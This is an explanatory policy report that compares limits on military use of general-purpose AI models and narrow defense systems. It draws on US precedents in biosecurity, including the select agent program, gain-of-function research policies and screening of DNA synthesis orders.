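# Governing General-Purpose AI Models and Narrow Defense AI Systems

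## What general-purpose models, narrow systems and use controls are

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence in two forms. One is a program that does a single job, such as finding vehicles in aerial images. The other is a language model that can summarize an intelligence report, write software, draft a plan for a strike and answer a question about payroll without being rebuilt for each task. Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about whether the language model needs limits on its military use that the single-purpose program does not.

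The Pentagon has both general-purpose models and narrow systems. In April 2017 the deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work, set up Project Maven to help analysts keep up with the flood of video from drones. His founding memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), asked first for computer vision algorithms "for object detection, classification, and alerts". The initial goal was to spot 38 classes of object that regularly appear in such footage, according to Live Science's *Google Wants to Make Military Spy Drones Even Smarter*. *Defense Department Is Using Google’s AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (Vanian, 2018) gave trucks as one example. The Pentagon chose this small problem because outside experts had advised it to look for a tightly defined, data-heavy task where an occasional failure would not be disastrous,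 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for commercial chatbots, has no comparable task. It already offered Google's Gemini when the department began giving three million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok in September 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). Later that month, a senior official said more than two million people had used the platform in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Staff have used it to write reports to Congress, and officials have boasted about the practice (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) wants to try generative AI much more widely. The priorities on its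 *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* page include command and control, operational planning, weapons development, intelligence, human resources, legal analysis and financial systems.

### Narrow systems and general-purpose models

A narrow system is an AI system built and tested for one stated task. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) extends this to "a few very similar tasks" and gives playing chess, ranking web search results and classifying animal species as examples. A narrow system can still be complex or dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts self-driving cars as narrow, and a weapon that selects its own targets can be narrow too.

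Developers can test a narrow system because of how they build it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a study of AI in British policing, sets out the steps. The developer first fixes the task, then gathers examples that people have labeled with the right answer. Training adjusts the model to shrink the gap between its output and that answer. For a vehicle-finder, the examples are video frames in which somebody has marked the trucks. Testers can keep some marked frames back and count how often the system misses a truck or reports one that is not there. They can split the count by terrain or time of day to see where the errors cluster. Because the task stays the same from one deployment to the next, a finding in one place is useful in another. Relins and Birks claim that people could find the faults in narrow tools, but they point to criminal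 justice as proof that this has not made the tools safe.

A general-purpose model is an AI model, trained on broad data, that can do many tasks its makers did not list in advance. Claude, GPT and Gemini are examples. Such models are also called foundation models. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) borrows a definition from earlier researchers, who describe a model that people can adapt "to a wide range of downstream tasks". The legal definition in the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission quotes in its guidance, requires "significant generality" and competence at many distinct tasks. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models.

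Developers make these models in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and learns patterns in them. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. The model usually acquires its refusals, meaning its tendency to decline certain requests, at this stage. Nobody has to specify tasks such as summarizing intelligence or answering payroll questions at any point in training.

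A tester can check whether a narrow system correctly spotted a truck in an image, but a summary of forty intelligence reports has no single correct version. Every sentence in it can be true while the one fact that mattered is missing. Relins and Birks argue that most open-ended work of this kind has no agreed standard of success, so nobody can compute a meaningful error rate for it. A user can also give a general model a new job by typing a request, whereas a narrow system needs new data and engineers for each one.

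A *model* is the trained program, and a *system* is the model plus the parts that make it usable. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, web access and other components. Developers can train the model to refuse certain requests, or they can add a filter to the system to block certain requests and answers. A customer who gets the model without the system does not get the filter.

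The other distinction is who holds the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Open source is slightly different because it normally also involves releasing things like code and training data. Customers use a closed model by sending requests to a computer that the developer or a cloud company runs, but they can run an open-weight model entirely on their own machines, where the developer can't shut it off. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, examines what open-weight models could offer the Pentagon, including a wider choice of suppliers.

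### A difference of degree

Developers can build a narrow system from a general-purpose model, so no sharp line separates the two kinds. One way is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a large collection of radiological images. Another way is to leave the model unchanged and put it inside a product with one function, such as a customer service chatbot. A defense contractor could use either method to make a vehicle-finder from a general model that accepts images, and an analyst using it might never know it was built that way.

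Drawing the line between general-purpose and narrow models takes judgment. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the first test is the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10²³ operations for models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a model above the threshold still falls outside the category if it can only transcribe speech or forecast the weather. The law firm Freshfields notes that a model below the threshold can count as general if it is competent at enough things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt models of that type to several other problems in biology, though many people would call it specialized.

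Relins and Birks think regulators should classify a system as general if a general model performs any step in it. The distinction, they write, "must follow the model, not the wrapper", because the packaged system still has the model's faults: learned bias, outputs with no fixed bounds, and fluent justifications that may have little to do with how it reached an answer. This argument is most persuasive when the packaged tool still writes prose for somebody to act on. If the tool can output only "truck" or "no truck", testers can count its errors much as they would for any other detector, even if it runs on a general model. However, a buyer with access to the underlying model can later remove the wrapper and use the model for other tasks.

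### What a use control attaches to

A use control is any rule or technical measure that limits what a technology may be used for, or who may use it. It applies to the item, the capability, the use or the user, and that choice largely determines who can enforce it. For an AI model, the possible enforcers are the developer that trained it, the host whose computers run it, the buyer, a regulator and the courts.

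List-based control restricts items by name, as when a pharmacist requires a prescription for any drug on a list. Compliance is easy to check because an inspector needs only the name, but a new compound isn't covered until somebody adds it. Many security rules work the same way. CFG's *Double-edged tech* describes how the 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and sensitive technology, maintain lists of goods and software with both civilian and military uses. A regulator writes the list and issues licenses, and courts punish those who ignore it. For AI, the listed item would be a named model or the file that holds its weights, and the list would need frequent updates because developers often replace their models.

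**Capability-based controls** cover anything that can produce a stated effect, whether or not it is on a list, so they also apply to new products. Many countries, for example, treat an electric bicycle as a motor vehicle if its motor can push it past a set speed. A bicycle's speed is easy to measure, but finding out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes experts, access to the model and an adequate test. CFG points out that evaluations of AI models lack internationally accepted standards and can miss abilities that emerge afterward. The developer is usually best placed to run such tests and to hold a model back. A regulator can order the tests, provided it has staff who understand the results.

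**Use controls** restrict what people do with a system, regardless of what it is or who owns it, much as traffic law bans holding a phone while driving. They depend on someone being able to see violations. The developer of a hosted AI model can write a usage policy prohibiting certain uses and train the model to refuse some requests, and the host can keep logs and cut off accounts. When the buyer is a military working on classified networks, outsiders may see very little, and enforcement falls mainly to the buyer's own lawyers and commanders, with courts involved only later, if at all. A use limit achieves little without a means of enforcement. DJI, the largest maker of commercial drones, has said it opposes turning them into weapons, but armies have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025, *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace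 and Security*).

Some controls limit who may use a system, much as a driving license limits who may drive but not where they go. A host can check customers before it opens an account, and a regulator can require it to do so. A buyer can restrict a tool to trained staff. The weakness of these controls is that approved users can still do harmful things.

In practice, rule-makers combine these approaches. A prescription names both a drug and a patient, and a military contract can name a model, the offices that may use it and the purposes that are off limits. Open weights weaken most of these combinations, because once someone has downloaded the model, the developer has no account to close and no log to read. Enforcement is then left to the buyer, the regulator and the courts.

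### Dual use and the life sciences

A technology is "dual use" if it can serve both peaceful or beneficial ends and harmful or military ones. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, coined the term in the 1990s to emphasize that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had civilian purposes. Export-control officials still use it in that civil-and-military sense. Others use it more loosely, for anything with a good purpose and a harmful one that its makers did not intend. These two distinctions often divide uses differently. An army that uses a chatbot for payroll is putting a civilian tool to a harmless military use, while a criminal who uses one to extort money is causing harm that is not military.

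Dual use is also very common. Boulanin and colleagues give the examples of machetes and the Toyota pick-up trucks that ISIS favored a decade ago. They think AI stands out because it lowers the skill that some attacks require, lets attackers work at a larger scale and may enable new kinds of harm. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma*, written at OpenAI, that broad capabilities make it easy to adapt a civilian model for military work, so rival governments find it harder to tell civilian models from military ones and may misread what they see.

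Biology is a natural place to look for precedents, because policymakers there have had to deal with both specific dangers and general methods. A government can list dangerous organisms and control who holds them, as the United States does. But biologists also have methods that work on any organism. A machine that makes DNA to order will produce a sequence for a vaccine project or for a pathogen, and a list of organisms does not by itself determine who may use the machine or what they may order from it. A narrow military system is a little like a listed organism, in that a regulator knows what it is before writing the rule, while a general-purpose model is more like a method that works on any organism.

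The likeness is limited because pathogens and laboratory equipment are physical and can be locked up or stopped at a border, whereas CFG stresses how easily people can share models and algorithms. But AI is easier to control when a company hosts a closed model, because the company can watch how customers use it and change the terms, while nobody can recall a laboratory method after publication.

### The question

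Suppose that a narrow detector and a general-purpose model both pick out vehicles for the same analyst, in the same war and under the same orders. Should the general-purpose model face different limits because of everything else it can do? Those limits could be extra tests before anyone uses the model, a ban, written in advance, on certain uses, or a continuing say for the company that made it. They need not be stricter in every respect.

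One view is that the law should govern the use, whatever the tool. An unlawful attack is unlawful whether the target came from a detector, a chatbot or a map. The international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons already works this way. As CFG notes, its job is to stop their spread whether or not AI played a part. On this view, a general model needs no special regime and should follow the rules on targeting when it helps with targeting, and the rules on personnel records when it handles payroll.

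The other answer is that a tool with no fixed purpose needs limits of its own. Rules about a use depend on someone having identified that use, and with a general model that may happen only when an officer types the request. Relins and Birks take this position on policing and want forces to prefer a narrow tool wherever one is feasible, and to pause operational use of general models until researchers have evidence about how they behave in police work. On the military side, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that debate about foundation models has focused on hypothetical help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected the models' present use in surveillance and targeting.

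The disagreement has already come up in contracts, where Anthropic wanted two limits on military use of Claude and the Pentagon wanted to allow any lawful use. But people do not always fall entirely on one side. Someone can want the same law of targeting to apply to every tool and still want a general-purpose model to pass separate tests before it has any role in targeting.

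## US rules for listed pathogens and experiments

The United States first controlled dangerous organisms and later tried to control dangerous experiments too. The rules for organisms list each one by name and have changed little in two decades. Rules for experiments have been harder to write, and the government has revised them four times since 2012, most recently in July 2026. Scientists still disagree about what they cover.

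### The select agent program

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on a federal list, and nobody in the United States may possess one without registration and security checks. Congress first ordered controls in 1996, after a man in Ohio bought plague bacteria by mail, but those controls covered only shipments between laboratories. After anthrax spores mailed to journalists and senators in 2001 killed five people, Congress passed a law extending the controls to possession. The federal health department (HHS) put the law into effect with its rule *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS, now runs the program jointly with the Department of Agriculture.

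HHS lists the agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture lists those that threaten animals or crops. Some agents are on both lists. Ebola virus, ricin and foot-and-mouth disease virus are select agents. The law requires the departments to review their lists every two years, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). After one such review, they removed five agents, effective January 2025, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that pass from livestock to people. Those three had been among the agents that laboratories most often registered with the CDC, according to the 2024 annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program.

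A laboratory that wants to hold a listed agent sends in a form naming the agents, the people who will have access, the rooms and the work. Inspectors check the site before the program issues a certificate, which the laboratory must normally renew every three years. At the end of 2024, 230 organizations held a certificate, most of them universities or state and local government bodies. They must also get approval before changing what they do. Officials approved 960 amendments that year, and 551 of them modified work that the program had already approved.

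Each person who will have access also needs approval. The FBI searches its records for anything that makes the applicant a "restricted person" under federal law, such as a felony conviction or unlawful presence in the country. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval, and the FBI had identified 18 restricted persons during the year. This check cannot detect an insider with a clean record. The FBI concluded that the 2001 letters came from an Army scientist whose job involved anthrax and who died before any trial.

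Inspections continue after registration, and the program carried out 196 in 2024. Laboratories need permission before they transfer an agent, and they must immediately report any theft, loss or release. A worker's exposure inside the building counts as a release. In 2024, laboratories reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases, and none of the releases made anyone ill.

When inspectors find serious violations, the program can put the laboratory on a corrective plan, suspend or revoke its registration, or refer it for fines. The statute caps these fines at $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organization, before adjustment for inflation. Possessing a listed agent without registration is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Officials seldom use the harsher measures. In 2024 they suspended or revoked no registrations, referred one laboratory for investigation, and notified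 the FBI of 14 matters.

A list suits this job because an organism is a physical thing with a fairly stable identity. A laboratory can test whether a sample is plague, and an inspector can check a freezer's contents against the inventory. Scientists know before they start whether the rules apply to them. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, argue against using pathogen lists to test AI models but accept that the lists remain useful for controlling access to whole organisms.

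The program reports that since it began in 2003, regulated work with select agents has killed no laboratory workers and made nobody outside a laboratory ill. That is a good record, but it covers only listed agents in registered laboratories. The virus that causes COVID-19 is not a select agent. The 2024 list does include certain hybrids of it with the earlier SARS virus, and for that entry regulators had to describe a deliberate modification as well as name an organism. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) also lists a few restricted experiments that a registered laboratory may not carry out without separate approval. Both were small steps toward regulating what scientists do with an organism.

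### From organisms to experiments

In 2004 a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. It identified seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they went ahead:

- making a vaccine ineffective
- making a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- making a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
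- making a pathogen spread more easily
- changing which species a pathogen infects
- helping a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- turning a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

None of these names an organism. The committee wanted scientists to review proposals for such work before it began, mostly through committees that universities already had. It did not want a ban, because much of this work also helps people make vaccines and drugs.

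A second National Research Council committee, led by Stanley Lemon and David Relman, criticized lists more directly in 2006. Pannu and colleagues quote its warning about "the limitations inherent in any agent-specific threat list". Biologists increasingly combine parts from several organisms to produce a new trait, so a dangerous result doesn't have to start with a listed pathogen. The committee wanted policymakers to focus on the properties that make a pathogen dangerous and on how new technology could alter them. It also considered attempts to predict exactly how a terrorist or hostile state would misuse biology futile.

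The government's first policy on such research, issued in March 2012, still used a list of agents. It dealt with "dual-use research of concern", meaning life-science research that somebody could readily misapply to cause serious harm to the public. A federally funded project came under the policy only if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins and was expected to produce at least one of seven effects on a second list, which resembled Fink's. Reviewers then decided whether the project met the definition. Making a listed bacterium easier to store could count, because stability was one of the listed effects, but making an unlisted virus deadlier could not. A companion policy in 2014 made universities responsible for finding and reviewing these projects.

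H5N1 bird flu has killed many of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from person to person. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both funded by the US government, each produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. When the teams tried to publish, a federal advisory board recommended that the journals leave out the methods. Supporters of the research thought health officials could use the results to recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics feared a laboratory accident or someone copying the work.

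The 2012 policy appeared during this dispute. It covered both studies because its agent list included highly pathogenic bird flu and its effect list included increased transmissibility. In the same week, the advisory board reconsidered revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's, and both came out in full that year. The experts agreed that this was research of concern but disagreed about what to do. By then the viruses already existed, and a review at the funding stage would have come much earlier.

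The government paused funding for some experiments of this type in 2014 and replaced the pause in 2017 with review by an HHS panel. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that the panel "only ever reviewed a handful of experiments and allowed almost all". It may have reviewed so few because few projects qualified. Critics cited by the magazine believe that dangerous projects never reached the panel, which is plausible because it depended on others to refer them.

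### The 2024 policy and its replacement

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy combined these arrangements into one policy with two categories. Category 1 kept the 2012 method of matching an agent with an effect, but expanded the lists to cover every select agent, many other high-risk pathogens, and nine effects instead of seven. Coverage still depended on which agents were named. UCLA's published list of Category 1 agents for its researchers, for example, names several exclusions, including HIV and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis.

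Category 2 covered research that could create a pathogen capable of causing a human pandemic, or make an existing pathogen more capable of causing one, regardless of which organism the scientists started with. Both the university and the federal department funding the project had to approve it. Researchers could quickly look up whether an agent was in Category 1, but to decide whether an experiment was in Category 2, they had to predict what it would produce.

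The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that gives a pathogen new and more harmful properties. The order also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the effects listed in the order were similar to those in the earlier policies. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which the earlier policies did not cover.

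The replacement took more than fourteen months. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Its seven effects closely follow the 2012 list, but it no longer lists specific agents. The policy applies to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm people, animals or plants, or spoil food or equipment. Work counts as dangerous gain-of-function research only if it could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions or a costly loss of farm trade.

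Work that aims at one of the seven effects, achieves it or runs a substantial risk of doing so can get no federal money if it also meets the test of consequences. This is a big change from 2012, when the same finding led to a review. The H5N1 studies would probably be ineligible today. If a project only has the potential to produce one of these effects, it can still get funding after the following steps:

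1. The lead researcher decides whether the project might qualify and confirms the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the researcher and a panel of at least five experts at the institution weigh its risks and benefits.
3. If the funding agency is interested, they write a fuller assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it does not produce the banned effect.
4. A single independent federal board reviews the plan and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.

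The board may audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers have declared harmless. Scientists who unexpectedly get a dangerous result must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

As of early December 2026, the select agent regulations remain fully in force because the July policy does not change them. The policy has formally replaced the older rules on experiments, but not all of its deadlines have passed. The review board was due in October and guidance to institutions in mid-November, while universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their panels. On July 28, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)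 that it was working with the administration to implement the policy. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system is in place.

Laboratories that take no federal money are mostly outside the policy. The government "strongly" encourages them to follow similar procedures and warns that not doing so could affect later applications for funds. It acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new law. By contrast, a private company that holds anthrax must register even if it takes no federal money.

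### The mousepox study under each rule

In 2001 researchers in Canberra reported an unexpected result from their work on a vaccine to make pest mice infertile. They had altered mousepox virus, which does not infect people, to carry the vaccine. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and many that had been vaccinated against it. Smallpox belongs to the same group of viruses, so readers worried that someone could use a similar change to defeat vaccination in humans.

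If an American university had proposed the same study with federal funding, the select agent program would not have covered it, because mousepox virus is not on the list. The study would not have required registration or inspection. The program would apply if someone later wanted to try the change on smallpox virus, which is among its most tightly controlled agents, but it cannot control an idea that scientists have already published.

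The study would also have gone through under the 2012 policy. The altered virus was more harmful and overcame vaccination, which matched two of the seven effects on the policy's list. But the research also had to involve one of the 15 listed agents, and mousepox was not among them. The 2024 policy would probably not have covered it either. Mousepox was not a Category 1 agent, and Category 2 concerned pandemics in people, which a mouse virus was not expected to cause.

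The July 2026 policy covers mousepox because its definition of a biological agent includes anything that causes disease in animals. The experiment's effects again match those in the policy. It is less obvious that a mouse virus could have serious consequences for society, but the policy counts dangerous information as a possible harm, and a reviewer could reasonably decide that this result qualified.

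It is still unclear when anybody would have noticed. The team was trying to make mice infertile, and the policy counts an effect as potential only if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", so a researcher could have honestly declared the project harmless. Two other Canberra scientists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued later in 2001 that existing research made the result predictable, so a well-informed panel might have foreseen it. If the panel had missed it too, the team would have had to stop and report once the mice died, but the knowledge would already have existed. The policy only suggests that journals consider extra review before publishing such findings.

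A broad rule also covers a lot of harmless work. Many laboratories study animal viruses that pose no threat to people, and under the 2026 policy they all have to consider whether a project might produce one of the seven effects. Most of them didn't have to do this under the agent lists.

### A ban based on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, restricts biological agents by purpose and quantity instead of listing organisms or experiments. Under Article I, states may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion, and it also covers organisms that have not been created yet. Article I also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile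 purposes.

The mousepox study would have been lawful under the convention, since controlling pests is a peaceful purpose. A government that made the same virus to learn how to defeat an enemy's vaccines would violate it. Nobody could tell the two projects apart by examining the virus, so an inspector would need to see plans, budgets and quantities, and perhaps question the people involved.

The convention also binds governments. The select agent program lets government laboratories hold dangerous pathogens once they have registered, and in 2024 about 13 percent of the registered organizations were federal. The convention forbids the government to turn those pathogens into weapons, however well it guards them. Neither a military customer nor a national law can authorize an exception.

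The convention's ban has been weakly enforced. The Soviet Union joined and still ran an enormous secret weapons program. The treaty has no inspectors, and talks on a verification system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The purpose of secret work is also hard to judge. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials considered this defensive and therefore legal. Some arms control experts disagreed, because the same work in another country would have looked like weapons development.

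The July 2026 policy takes most of its broad definition of a biological agent from the criminal law that Congress passed in 1990 to carry out this treaty. The broad definition does little harm in that law, because a person with a peaceful purpose commits no offense. The policy lacks that protection, so scientists with peaceful aims can lose their funding because of what an experiment might produce.

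### Clear lists and flexible outcomes

The case for lists is mainly practical. Pannu and colleagues, who prefer rules based on capabilities, acknowledge that lists set clear boundaries and make policies easy to follow. That clarity matters more as penalties get heavier. Imprisoning someone for keeping plague bacteria without registration is fair because they could have looked up the rule. Prison would be much harder to justify for failing to foresee what a virus would do, and the July policy relies mainly on withdrawing funding and punishing false declarations.

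Critics argue that lists become outdated. Pathogen lists are "both too specific and too ambiguous for many of the uses" people find for them, according to earlier work quoted by Pannu and colleagues. A close relative of a listed virus can be just as dangerous but remain free of controls. When scientists use a few genes from a listed organism, its name alone does not determine whether the controls apply to the result. Pannu and colleagues also warn that a list can make officials feel safer than they should and stop them watching for new dangers.

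An outcome rule avoids those problems but needs good judgment from everyone who applies it. HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, claims that the July policy turns several complicated and subjective policies into "a single, clear standard" (*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). Many scientists disagree. Even some who favor tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will make the rules more confusing, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who favors tighter regulation, thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict, the Chinese site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The microbiologists' society ASM told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk banning research that helps to detect and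 treat disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

Tuberculosis is a good test of these complaints. It spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. The 2024 policy named tuberculosis among its exclusions, which kept ordinary research on it out of Category 1. The 2025 order had no such list, and 虎嗅网 reported that about half of the 40 projects it halted concerned tuberculosis. They were to remain on hold under the new policy. Some of that work may be risky, for instance if it produces bacteria that resist treatment. But a rule meant to stop the most dangerous research in biology should probably not halt so much work on one curable disease.

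The government could reduce the problem by combining the two approaches, using an outcome rule for unfamiliar work and publishing lists of work the rule clearly does or does not cover. The agencies' guidance could supply examples for these lists. The July policy already uses lists where names are easy to check. For example, officials are to publish a list of foreign countries, institutions and people that may not take part in federally funded research.

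Rules that apply only to a named laboratory method also leave gaps. For nearly 50 years NIH has had safety guidelines for work with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources. The guidelines don't cover work with a natural pathogen, even one that is equally dangerous. In August 2026 the agency proposed extending its rules to all biohazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk research (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)). Much like the argument against agent lists, its reasoning is that the danger depends on what the work involves and might produce, and the name of a technique is a poor guide to either.

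Lists of organisms have also become less useful in practice, because scientists can now build some viruses from pieces of manufactured DNA without getting a sample from anyone. The select agent program works best when a laboratory has to get a dangerous virus from somebody who already has it, because officials can then check both the sender and the recipient.

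## How DNA synthesis, a general method, came to be screened

A laboratory can order DNA online. The customer sends a sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T for DNA's four building blocks, and a company makes the molecule and ships it. Some orders are for short single strands, called oligonucleotides, and others are for whole genes thousands of letters long. Scientists can join such pieces into the complete genome of a virus. They can also make DNA in their own laboratory with a machine called a benchtop synthesizer.

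DNA synthesis is a general method because the process is the same whether the DNA encodes a vaccine gene or a toxin gene. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed restricting the method itself by licensing the instruments and chemicals, as well as checking every order against the select agents, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. US policy has adopted order screening but not licensing. Synthetic DNA is fundamental to American biotechnology, according to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, and licenses would have burdened many harmless projects to catch a rare dangerous one. In 2006 the federal advisory board that later reviewed the H5N1 papers recommended focusing on the point when someone orders DNA and a digital sequence becomes a physical molecule. Mehta and Hopkins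 (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, still consider this the best place to intercept misuse.

In December 2004, Congress had already made the unauthorized synthesis of smallpox virus a crime, with a sentence of 25 years to life. The law covered any virus with more than 85 percent of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably included the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies feared that filling an ordinary order could make them party to a serious crime, and the advisory board asked for the law's repeal.

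### The steps an order passes

Practice varies between companies, but an order for synthetic DNA usually goes through these steps:

1. The company confirms who the customer is and checks the name against government lists of barred buyers. It also looks for warning signs, such as an odd payment method or a stated use that doesn't fit the customer's job.
2. Software compares the sequence with databases of known genes, including those of regulated pathogens and toxins. It also compares the proteins that the DNA would encode.
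3. If the closest match is a regulated agent, a human expert reviews the order. The expert can approve it, ask for more checks on the customer or reject it.
4. When the company needs more information, it asks what the DNA is for and looks for evidence of a legitimate need, such as a post at a known laboratory, publications or references.
5. If doubts remain, the company refuses the order and contacts the FBI. It keeps a record either way.

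Related organisms share many genes, so a match to a regulated organism's DNA is weak evidence of danger on its own. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 federal rules did not count a sequence as a concern if an unregulated organism had an identical one.

Suppose a university researcher orders an Ebola gene for a vaccine project. The software flags the gene, and the company confirms that the laboratory does such work before shipping the DNA. The company should not fill the same order from somebody with no laboratory and no explanation. It learns what the DNA is from the sequence and gets some idea of why the person wants it from the customer check.

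### Poliovirus, horsepox and the first guidance

Scientists at Stony Brook in New York caused alarm in 2002 by building working poliovirus from DNA made to order. Two decades earlier, other researchers had shown that a DNA copy of poliovirus could infect cells, but they had made the copy from the virus itself. The Stony Brook team needed only the published sequence. Eckard Wimmer, a member of the team, called the study a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing".

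By then an early DNA company, Blue Heron, had agreed to test software that compared orders with select agent sequences, but many of its competitors did not screen. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a fragment of the smallpox genome using an invented company name and the address of a London house. Although the fragment was only 78 letters long, out of about 185,000, and the reporter had taken advice on making it as safe as possible, the purchase publicly embarrassed the industry.

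The companies then disagreed about how to screen. Expert review was expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. In 2009 two of the largest firms proposed a fully automatic check against a prepared list of dangerous sequences, which would have been faster and cheaper. Critics thought it was weaker than the screening many firms already did, and the two firms withdrew the plan within months. That November they joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol kept review by a human expert.

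HHS published its first guidance in October 2010. It was voluntary and applied only to double-stranded DNA, the form in which companies sell whole genes. HHS asked companies to screen every such order closely enough to find a dangerous sequence of 200 base pairs, or letters, even inside a longer sequence. HHS agreed with critics that the number was arbitrary. It left oligonucleotides out of the guidance because building a pathogen from them was harder and screening them would have burdened their makers more.

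In January 2018 the Canadian virologist David Evans and colleagues reported that they had built horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not regulated, but it belongs to the same group as smallpox, and scientists had thought viruses in that group were too large and awkward to build this way. The White House science office (OSTP) began reviewing the screening guidance that year, but the review soon stalled, and HHS restarted it in 2020.

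The result was HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), which was still voluntary. It lowered the minimum length for screening from 200 letters to 50 and covered single strands and RNA, DNA's chemical relative, as well as double-stranded DNA. *The Guardian*'s fragment would have been too short for the 2010 guidance but long enough for this one. HHS also asked companies to consider whether several short orders could be combined into something dangerous, and its recommendations covered researchers, resellers and the makers of benchtop synthesis machines.

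### Screening as a condition of federal money

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, directed agencies to make screening a condition of research grants. Under OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), federally funded scientists would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers only from companies that followed the framework. This gave the government influence over sellers it didn't regulate directly, because federally funded organizations make up roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA, according to an estimate in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

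*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the framework's two stages. Companies were to screen for sequences of 200 letters from April 26, 2025, and of 50 letters from October 13, 2026. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed the order that suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The replacement took 18 months. Epstein and colleagues found that, in the meantime, some academic researchers were unsure which rules applied.

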